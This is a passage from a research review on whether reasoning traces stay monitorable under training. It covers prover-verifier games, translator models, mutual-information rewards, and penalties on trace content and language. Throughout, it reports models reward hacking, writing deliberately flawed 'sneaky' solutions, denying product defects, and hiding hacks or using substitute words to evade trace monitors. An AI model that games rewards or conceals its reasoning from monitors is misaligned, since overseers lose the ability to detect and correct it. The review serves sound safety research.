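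Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't know how steeply the achievable reward rises with drift, and that they have no experiment testing Theorem 3. Instead, they cite DeepSeek's report that a reward for keeping to one language reduced performance. This is evidence of some loss in one case, but the theorem doesn't determine how large the loss would be elsewhere.

A KL penalty could encourage a mismatch between the trace and the answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Changing a long trace adds to the penalty at many tokens, while changing the answer adds to it at only a few, so training favours changing the answer. When the reward is for correct answers, this shortcut works only if the model can find the answer without writing out the steps. As models become able to solve harder problems without written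 steps, a strong penalty on the whole reply could leave the trace in ordinary prose but make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

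## Can models be trained to reason so that weaker checkers can follow?

A KL penalty discourages unusual text, but a trace in ordinary language can still be hard to check. Some researchers therefore reward a model when a less capable reader can use what it writes. The reader is usually a smaller model, which stands in for people who will have to check work they couldn't have done themselves.

### The prover and the verifier

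Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this idea at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

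Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models to keep solutions checkable. The prover, a strong model, writes solutions. The verifier, a much smaller model typically trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A program that knows the true answers labels the examples, which come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning. The prover is prompted to write a helpful solution half the time and a "sneaky" one with a subtle flaw the other half. Both models restart from their original weights in the next round, but the verifier's examples now include the latest sneaky solutions, so the prover has to find new ways to mislead the verifier.

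For each problem the prover writes a batch of solutions, and a program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each one's score. The reward depends on the result:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, scored 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, scored 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or incorrect, scored below average | −1 | −1 |

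A helpful prover therefore loses more reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores low than for an incorrect one that the verifier scores 0.8 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

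One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky solutions changed during training. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error and gave 75. A reader can catch the first mistake by checking the arithmetic, but has to compare the solution with the question to catch the second.

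### What legibility cost

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge, even though no person took part in the training. In the main human test, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from the last round of training as accurately as the original prover's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

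The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to fool it, and these needed more and more training to succeed. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth as much compute as the prover remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

Training for legibility gained only about half as much accuracy as training for correctness alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at 60% with legibility training and 80% with correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues think their comparison may overstate the tax, because they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less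 accurate but more legible. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They didn't tune the training settings for each verifier size, so poor settings could also explain the failures.

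These results come from one set of easy problems with known answers. A verifier can't learn from labelled examples when nobody can tell which solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues hoped, but did not show, that legibility learned on checkable problems would carry over to others. Their models also used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so rewarding good explanations could restrict the models' reasoning. The researchers suggested that a second model might write the explanation instead.

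### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver for correctness alone, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

The translator's objective is:

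R = ½ · E[r(v(τ(s)), F) + r(v(τ′(s, y)), W)]

Here s is the solver's solution, y is the true answer, τ and τ′ are the faithful and sneaky translators, and v is the verifier's score. F is 1 if the faithful translation keeps the solver's answer and 0 otherwise, and W is 1 if the sneaky translation gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The function r rewards any translation that fits its role more than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, it rewards higher verifier scores more. The verifier's objective is to classify all the translations correctly.

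Kim and Lee analyze the game's equilibria, assuming that the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators then respond as well as they can. They prove that at any equilibrium, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct translations and rejects every solution with a wrong answer. Conversely, any strategies with these properties form an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for the original game.

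The theorem doesn't guarantee that the translations are readable. Its proof relies on the existence of a perfect verifier, which could solve every problem itself and look only at the final answer. The translator could then write "45" with no explanation and still satisfy the equilibrium conditions. The translator needs to explain its answers only if the verifier's ability is limited, and the theorem doesn't cover a verifier too weak to classify every solution correctly.

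In the experiments, the solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 test problems the accuracies were:

| System | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained solver | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the original way | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax on accuracy almost disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this, because the system copies its answers from a solver that never had to be legible. The comparison with the single prover may also exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee note that the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its poor score.

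It is less clear whether the translations are more legible. They became shorter and more structured, and sneaky translators took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, and a smaller verifier produced little visible improvement.

### Checking an answer is different from monitoring a model

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver's solution, even by a different method. Suppose a solver answers a chemistry question with option C because a note in the prompt recommended it, and says so in its trace. The translator has to convince a verifier that C is correct, and a chemical argument will do that better than an admission about the note. The most convincing translation would therefore leave out the solver's reliance on the note, which is the evidence a monitor needs.

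The translation can still help someone who only wants to know whether C is right. It could also expose some misbehaviour, such as a deliberately wrong proof, because an argument for a false conclusion must contain a mistake. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as this ability to verify a solution regardless of how the prover reached it.

Even for verification, the objective rewards the translator for making the solver's wrong answers convincing. The reward Kim and Lee actually used instead penalizes above-average verifier scores for wrong answers, but it gives below-average scores a flat penalty of 2. Normalized scores can't exceed about 1.7 in their batches of four, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer is still penalized less than an unconvincing one.

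A translator avoids most of the legibility tax by leaving the solver's original trace unchanged, but that trace is what a monitor would have to read. The solver was trained for correct answers with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the same weak value DeepSeek used, so its trace can drift or carry hidden bits much as R1's could.

### Do capable models write traces that weaker ones can use?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful existing traces are to a weaker reader. They gave small models increasingly long portions of a larger model's trace, from the first 2% of the steps to the whole trace, and let them finish the problem each time. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all these portions. If a small model can find the answer from the halfway point onward, the trace scores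 about 50%. If it succeeds only after reading the final step, the score is close to zero.

Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. The small models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows results for seven of the 12 open models.

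| Model | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by transfer utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

Capable models can write traces that weaker models can use, but they don't always. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most capable models' traces transfer worst. GPT-OSS-120B fits that pattern, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate models and also among the most useful to weaker ones. The reported correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, but the overall ranks of the 12 models give only about −0.17, which could easily be chance in so small a group.

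Length seems to matter more. The four models with the longest traces ranked in the top four for transfer utility, although their traces were also repetitive. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it (a correlation of 0.73). The ranking also changed little when they counted only the portions of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, so early mentions of the answer don't explain it.

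Short traces may be less useful because they leave out steps that a strong model can do without writing them down. If so, the problem could grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some changes to architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. It also predicts that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

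Transfer utility is related to the usable information in the steganographic gap, but it measures only what the weaker reader can do. A low score could come from hidden information, skipped steps or reasoning too difficult for a model with one billion parameters. Roytburg and colleagues made the last cause less likely by scoring only problems that all the larger models had solved, so the scores don't cover the hardest problems, on which people would most need help.

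A high transfer utility score means a trace helps someone reach the right answer, but it may not help them notice misbehaviour. In mathematics and logic, transfer utility partly predicted how well weak monitors could verify a trace, though the relationship was weaker for traces that depended on facts. Existing open reward models, which developers use to grade text during training, didn't consistently favour traces with high transfer utility, so training with them wouldn't necessarily make traces easier for weaker models to use.

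### Rewarding a trace for predicting the answer

The mutual-information objective that Bakker and Anwar describe in their post rewards a trace for being informative about what the same model goes on to do. Unlike prover-verifier games, it doesn't require labelled answers or a second model to read the solutions. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier version of the work by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, gives the details.

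For each prompt x, the model writes 16 traces and an output after each. The score for trace z with output o is:

score = log π(o | z, x) − log [(1/16) Σ π(o | zₖ, x)]

The first term is the log probability that the model gives its output after reading its own trace. The second is the log of the same output's average probability across all 16 traces. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 90% probability after one trace and 10% after each of the other 15. The average is 15%, so that trace makes the answer six times as likely as average and scores 2.6 bits. The score can't exceed four bits, because the trace is one of the 16 in the average.

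If the model would say "yes" with 90% probability after every trace, all the traces score zero. The objective therefore gives no credit for explaining behavior that is the same after every trace. For example, if a customer-service model would deny a product defect after any trace, a trace that admits the lie scores no higher than one that doesn't.

Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the output's length, multiply it by a constant and cap it, which gives a reward R. Training then maximizes:

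E[R(o, z, x)] − β · D(π(o | x, z) ‖ π₀(o | x, z))

Here π₀ is the model before this stage of training. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one covers only the output, given the trace. The trace can change freely, but the trained model should respond to any given trace roughly as the starting model would.

This gives some protection against new codes. If the trained model could decode an answer from a trace but the starting model couldn't, their output probabilities would differ, and the penalty would apply. But Anwar and colleagues cap the penalty at β/2 per output for stability. In one experiment the cap was 0.25, while the reward for an informative trace could reach 0.5, so an effective code could still have earned more reward than it lost to the penalty. In another, β was only 0.00001. The penalty also doesn't discourage codes that the starting model can already decode.

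### Three degraded models

The first experiment used a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had been rewarded for shorter traces on science questions. Another model graded the traces for coverage, meaning whether they contain the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer.

| Version | Accuracy | Coverage (0 to 1) | Median trace in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 45% | 0.89 | 886 |
| Compressed | 46% | 0.74 | 256 |
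| Mutual-information training, β = 0.05 | 47% | 0.81 | 341 |
| Mutual-information training, β = 0.01 | 46% | 0.86 | 598 |

With the weaker penalty (β = 0.01), the model recovered most of the lost coverage, and its traces were still about a third shorter than the original ones. With the stronger penalty, it recovered less coverage but kept its traces much shorter. The compressed traces had scored 0.96 for legibility, so their sentences were easy to read, and coverage had fallen because steps were missing. Restoring coverage made the traces longer but did not reduce accuracy.

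Anwar and colleagues then took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to cheat on programming tests while writing traces that fooled a monitor. They continued training it with only the mutual-information objective. The monitor's accuracy rose to about 79%, roughly where it had been before the model learned to cheat, and cheating fell below its original level.

The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-service agent. It had been trained on invented company documents that told it to conceal product defects and warned that a monitor would read its traces. When it had evidence of a defect, it denied the defect 76% of the time, and in 73% of cases a monitor correctly judged whether it was being deceptive. After 200 steps of mutual-information training, it disclosed the defect every time and the monitor was always right.

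The last result is weaker evidence about monitoring than it looks, because once the agent had stopped lying, a monitor that labeled every trace honest would also have been right every time. The programming experiment has the same problem to a lesser degree, because cheating fell there too. A better test would compare traces from models that misbehave equally often before and after training. The compression experiment comes closest, because accuracy barely changed, but it measured whether the reasoning was complete, not whether a monitor could catch anything.

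Bakker and Anwar's later results partly fill this gap. On models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded, the training made trace monitors better at predicting unsafe responses. It also improved predictions by probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

Training for informative traces can also change behaviour that the objective doesn't target. When Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way, the share of harmful or deceptive requests it carried out fell from 34% to between 5% and 12%. They tentatively suggest that the training brought the model's actions into line with safety-related reasoning it already had. The share of traces that mentioned being in a test fell from 12% to 7% at β = 0.1 but rose to 28% at β = 1, with only one run per setting. Models can also exploit the objective. When the cap on the reward was too high, one small model wrote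 very simple traces and degenerate outputs that scored well without solving the task.

### Why an unreadable trace can score well

The objective measures how informative a trace is to the model that wrote it. Suppose a model always starts its trace with "so" when it will answer "yes" and with "thus" when it will answer "no". If the two answers are equally common and the model has learned to use this code, that one word can score as well as a paragraph that openly argues for the answer, even though a person learns nothing from it.

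A trace written entirely in a private language would also score as well as the same trace in English, if the model could read both equally well.

A readable trace can also score well by being informative about the wrong thing. Let Y be the property that a monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If the output determines Y, the total splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

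Here O is the output, Z the trace and X the prompt. The first part is what the trace reveals about cheating, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. A trace that lists the program's variable names and layout makes the exact code much easier to predict, so it raises the second part. But it may not reveal whether the code recognizes the tests and returns memorized answers. A trace could also state the final answer without any reasoning, though Anwar and colleagues didn't see this happen.

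They did see informative traces that a monitor couldn't follow. In one experiment, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. It earned rewards for correct answers and for traces that made a monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left out steps and did them internally. The monitor rejected almost every trace, but the model still got nearly 60% of the answers right.

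Adding the mutual-information reward produced different results across five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it showed more of its work but sometimes included mistakes that it ignored when it answered. The remaining run produced what Anwar and colleagues describe as extreme steganography. It had by far the highest mutual information, and the monitor rejected most of its traces.

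The model in that run also became much worse at solving the equations. Its traces were informative about its answers, but the answers were often wrong, so it hadn't learned to reason effectively in a hidden form. This fits Schulz and colleagues' finding that steganographic reasoning is hard to learn. But the objective didn't discourage hidden reasoning, and a more capable model might have learned it.

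Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the score with a different model, such as the monitor. A private code would then get no reward, because the other model couldn't use it to predict the output. The reward would depend on what a particular reader can use, which makes the method more like a prover-verifier game. The objective would also lose one of its main advantages, that the model isn't trained against a monitor and so has no particular reader to learn to fool.

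## Does rewarding readable reasoning teach models to hide things?

The main objection to any reward that depends on the reasoning trace is that a model trained to satisfy a reader might learn what that reader overlooks instead of learning to write clearly. This objection rests on three premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One premise is that a readability reward puts optimization pressure on the trace, so training changes what the model writes there to raise a score. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't do this directly. Korbak and colleagues compare a trace under such training to a model's internal activations, because training shapes both only through their effect on the answer. The trace may therefore contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the output, such as a plan to cheat. They add that some pressure still reaches the trace indirectly.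 The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may also change the reasoning it writes.

Another premise is that judges make mistakes. In a simulated security test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full reasoning traces, it missed 51%, according to Exame. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records. The traces may have contained innocent explanations that the judge accepted. Training that rewarded such explanations would produce more of them.

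The remaining premise is that a model can score well with the judge without becoming more open. How easily it can do so depends on what the judge rewards. Suppose a model plans to pass a programming test by returning memorized answers, and writes in its trace, "The tests use only three inputs, so I'll return the expected values for those." A judge that scores only the clarity of the language should give this full marks. A judge that penalizes bad intentions will give it a low score, which the model can raise by abandoning the plan or by keeping the plan and leaving that sentence out.

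Korbak and colleagues discuss both kinds of reward together. They list style, length, valid steps and offensive content as things a developer might target in training. Most of the evidence concerns penalties on content.

### Penalties on content

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the traces and could often spot the hacking because the reasoning model described it openly. The researchers then lowered the reward when GPT-4o found signs of hacking in a trace.

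With light training of this kind, the model hacked less. With more training, it learned obfuscation. The signs of hacking disappeared from the traces, but much of the hacking continued. Developers therefore can't tell from the monitor's reports whether the model has stopped hacking or has only stopped mentioning it.

The result doesn't show whether the model did the missing reasoning internally or kept writing it in a form that the monitor didn't recognize. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* distinguishes between these possibilities by banning words that a model needs for its task.

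In one of its tasks, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model reads which side of a coin is up and then a series of clues about whether each flip changed the side. It must name the final side. The model normally tracks the coin in its trace, so Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and their colleagues penalized the words for the two sides. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0.1. The penalty for n uses of the banned words was 1 − exp(−0.075n), so ten uses cost at least 0.53. For a model that is right 98% of the time when it tracks the coin and half the time when it guesses, the rewards are roughly:

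| Strategy | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Track the coin openly, with ten banned words | 0.45 |
| Guess without tracking | 0.55 |
| Track the coin with unbanned substitutes | 0.98 |

The model learned to use substitutes. To test whether it relied on them, the researchers wrote the first entry of the trace themselves, always using the same substitute regardless of what the coin had done. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing. When they wrote the same opening without the substitute, accuracy stayed at 98%. So the model was still reasoning in its trace, and only the vocabulary had changed. A KL penalty during training, with the same β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1, did not prevent the change.

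In a multiplication task, the researchers extended the list of banned terms from one symbol to about 70. Each time, the model switched to an unlisted equivalent. In a third task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about what story characters believed and was penalized for writing certain characters' names. Its scores dipped when it nearly stopped using names and recovered as it learned other ways to refer to people. It then also replaced names that training had never penalized.

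Skaf and colleagues worry that this habit could spread much further, so that a developer who penalizes something as minor as swearing might end up with a model that conceals more serious things. They didn't test that, and it would be a much broader change than going from avoiding one name to avoiding another in the same kind of story.

The coin-flip result also took some effort to produce. Only one of three runs found a working set of substitutes within six hours. The researchers let the model master the task before introducing the penalties, kept its entropy high so it would try unusual tokens, and deducted 2 points from very short replies so it couldn't avoid the penalty by writing nothing. The monitor was a program that searched for exact strings, and a person reading the traces could work out the substitutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a content penalty can change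 a model's vocabulary without changing its reasoning, but weaker evidence that a model could fool a capable reader this way.

### Google's accidental penalty

A more realistic case came from a mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

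| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Terms related to hacking in the traces | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the trace did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to about 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. But the number of traces that disclosed a hack fell by only about a tenth, so the model must also have used fewer of those words when it did disclose one.

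Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the trace. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The 26% rise could have a different cause, since reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable scoring tends to increase hacking anyway.

These figures don't suggest that the reasoning contains a code. A model may be able to exploit a test without writing out any steps, so it can leave the exploit out of its reasoning without performing any worse.

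The case also shows how easily a penalty for taking shortcuts can end up punishing honesty about them. Google intended to discourage shortcuts, but a grader that can see the trace will find them most easily where the model admits to them, so the penalty is highest for the shortcuts the model discloses.

### Does the objection apply to clear language?

In all three experiments, the model lost reward for disclosing something that helped it earn reward elsewhere. Hacking raised the task score, and the model needed the coin's position to answer correctly. It could avoid the penalty and still earn the other reward only by hiding what it used.

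A model can describe a hack or a coin in plain English and still earn the full reward for clear language, so that reward doesn't create this conflict. The model also learned readable English in pretraining, so training doesn't have to search for it. I therefore expect a pure reward for form to cause much less concealment than a penalty on content.

There is less direct evidence, but it points the same way. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained models to write traces that reflect how they reach their answers, with other models acting as listeners. GPT-OSS-20B then rated the traces for legibility on four sets of reasoning problems. Training for faithfulness alone raised the average rating by 1.5 points over the original model, while training for correctness alone lowered it by 2.1. So rewarding traces that others can use made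 them slightly clearer. OpenAI's prover-verifier games also made solutions easier for people to check. But neither result concerns models with something to gain by hiding things, so we can't tell from them whether a legibility reward is safe for a model that has learned to hack.

In practice, it's hard to build a judge that responds only to form. A language model asked to rate how clear and sensible a trace is may well give a lower score to a clearly written plan to cheat. The developer would then be penalizing content unintentionally, much as Google did. Developers can check for this by giving the judge pairs of equally well-written traces, only one of which admits to cheating, and seeing whether the scores differ.

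Rewarding readability could remove useful evidence even if the judge ignored bad intentions. Models often write down half-formed plans, doubts and abandoned approaches, which make a trace untidy. A judge of style would prefer an orderly account, but a monitor may learn more from a clumsy "could just skip the test? no, they'd notice".

### An experiment in the opposite direction

In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, Roger trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it both for correct answers and for reasoning traces that didn't look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the traces' illegibility from 0 for ordinary algebra to 1 for random characters, based on their mathematical content, quality of language and ease of interpretation.

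The model soon learned to exploit the first version of the judge by writing a long stretch of nonsense and then solving the problem in normal English. The judge gave these traces high scores for illegibility, even though it had been instructed to focus on the part of the text that solved the problem and ignore distractors.

Roger then told the same judge to find the lines that looked most like regular mathematics and rate only those. This stopped the trick, and the model never found reasoning that was both illegible and useful. It wrote much the same nonsense for every problem, and its accuracy stayed far below what it could reach with readable reasoning. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps and produced roughly a billion tokens, ten times as much training as the model had needed to beat the weaker version of the judge.

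The design of the reward may have contributed to this failure. In the main run against the stronger judge, a reply in the correct format earned:

0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)

A readable, correct solution therefore earned 0.5, nonsense with a wrong answer earned 1.5, and an illegible trace with a correct answer earned 2.5. The model could triple its reward by writing nonsense, but to gain any more it would have had to find, by chance, an illegible code that still let it reach correct answers. Roger also warns that the model was small and that he didn't search widely for better training settings. One commenter expected useful illegible reasoning to need a model 10 to 1,000 times larger.

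The experiment's failure to find a useful code is mildly reassuring, and Skaf and colleagues also had trouble getting even simple substitutes to appear. But a model doesn't need a code to hide things from a judge that rewards readability. It can leave something out, as the model in Google's run did, or write a clear argument that has no effect on its answer.

The nonsense trick is the more worrying half because it works just as well in reverse. Roger's model surrounded its real reasoning with gibberish to look unreadable, and another model could surround unreadable reasoning with clear prose to look readable. To catch this, Roger's fix would have to be reversed so that the judge rated the least readable lines. That would still miss a trace written entirely in clear prose that the model ignores, which no judge can identify from the text alone. Detecting it takes an intervention like the one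 in the coin-flip study, where researchers changed the trace and checked whether the answer changed with it.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

If the danger comes from rewarding a model for pleasing a judge, a developer can instead teach readable reasoning by example before reinforcement learning begins. In supervised training, the model imitates traces that someone has written or selected rather than trying variations and keeping those that score well, so it has no opportunity to discover a judge's blind spots. The examples can also be edited traces, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) lists among the methods researchers have used to make models easier to monitor.

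Later training can undo the effect of this approach. DeepSeek gave R1 several thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning, and R1 still wrote some illegible traces in Jose's tests. Filtering out unreadable examples teaches a model to write readably, but if the developer also removes examples that mention cheating and leaves in those where the cheating goes unmentioned, the model learns to cheat without mentioning it.

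Other objectives reward a property of the trace that can be measured without a judge. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a trace as faithful if the information relevant to the answer passes through it from the prompt. Under this definition, a clear argument that the model ignores would be unfaithful, because the information would have reached the answer by another route. An objective based on this definition could therefore penalize an ignored argument that a readability judge would miss. However, a trace written in a private code could also satisfy this objective, as it could the mutual-information objective.

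A developer might not need to reward the trace at all. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested earlier reports that traces become more monitorable early in ordinary outcome-based training. They confirmed this, but found that it depends strongly on the training data, with varied tasks and instruction-following examples making the most difference. Better reasoning performance didn't imply better monitorability. They attribute the gains mainly to lower entropy and closer attention to the prompt, not to the model relying more on what it had written. Choosing data well avoids the risk of training against a judge, but it doesn't ensure that the trace produces the answer.

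A third approach uses a judge in training but keeps a second monitor out of it. If the judge's scores improve while the second monitor catches less, the model is probably just learning to score well with the judge. This works only if the second monitor misses different things than the judge does. AISI warned after its security test that models from the same family may fail in the same way. OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI's models to read the full traces, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective, according to Exame.

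The most useful second check may be one that doesn't depend on the trace. Google could count the hacks that the trace didn't mention because it could detect hacking in the solutions. If it had used only a trace monitor, the run would have looked successful.

Developers also have to be careful how they use the second monitor's results. Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines, but note that using a monitor to find and repair flaws in training tasks can put a kind of evolutionary pressure on traces across many runs. Both uses put far less pressure on traces than direct training does. Choosing one of eight saved versions passes at most three bits of information from the monitor to the final model, while Roger's longest runs gave the model feedback on about four million traces.

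### What developers say they do

In the Gemini 4 Argon report, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring its models' reasoning. It does use what the monitors find to fix flaws in its training tasks, and it urges other companies to preserve readable reasoning.

This policy removes one cause of concealment, but a model can be good at controlling its trace without such training. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally follow instructions to alter their traces better than OpenAI's do, and that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat trace monitoring when it has a reason to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers. He suspects that indirect pressure is part of why monitoring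 is getting harder.

Korbak and colleagues do not recommend a ban on training the trace. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could make the model itself much safer, and that this could justify a small loss of monitorability. They make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users, because doing so would give companies commercial and legal reasons to make the traces look safe.

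## What does restricting language, format or sampling achieve?

A developer can set rules that a simple program can check, such as requiring every trace to be in English, instead of relying on a judge of readability. The developer can reward a model for following a rule, block the tokens that would break it, or ask the model to follow it.

### Rewarding a single language

R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so when DeepSeek trained R1 it added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. DeepSeek adds this to the reward for a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a model that should be writing in English but writes a tenth of the words in Chinese loses 0.1. Mixing that much still increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points, so the reward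 doesn't rule out mixing.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a test of the reward on a seven-billion-parameter model that had started to mix languages during training. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward but stayed consistent for the whole run with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Sullivan and Koller cite this slight loss in coding as evidence that readable reasoning reduces performance, but it was measured on only one small model.

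The reward didn't eliminate language mixing. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave R1 and 11 other models logic puzzles in six languages. R1 almost never mixed languages when the puzzle was in English, but often did when it was in French or Hindi.

### Blocking the other languages

A developer can enforce a language more strictly by setting the probability of every token from other languages to zero. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this to QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model. When given the MATH-500 problems in Chinese, the model switched languages in 77% of its answers and averaged about seven switches per problem. Forcing it to write only Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

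Some of the language switches have an obvious use. For example, the model would write the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. It is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while the Chinese equivalents take two tokens, and one of them can also mean "pointless".

On fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, though, forcing the model to write Chinese raised its accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model handles these questions better in Chinese but switches to English out of habit. Wang and colleagues also found both gains and losses when they restricted three models distilled from R1 to particular scripts:

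| Language of the prompt | Task | What the model could write | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | MATH-500 | Chinese only | Down 5.6 points |
| Chinese | College entrance exam | Chinese only | Up |
| Hindi | Logic puzzles | Latin script only | Up by 44% or more, and roughly doubled at best |
| Arabic or Japanese | Logic puzzles | Latin or Chinese script only | Up |
| English, French or Chinese | Logic puzzles | The prompt's own script only | About the same |
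| English or French | Logic puzzles | Chinese script only | Down |

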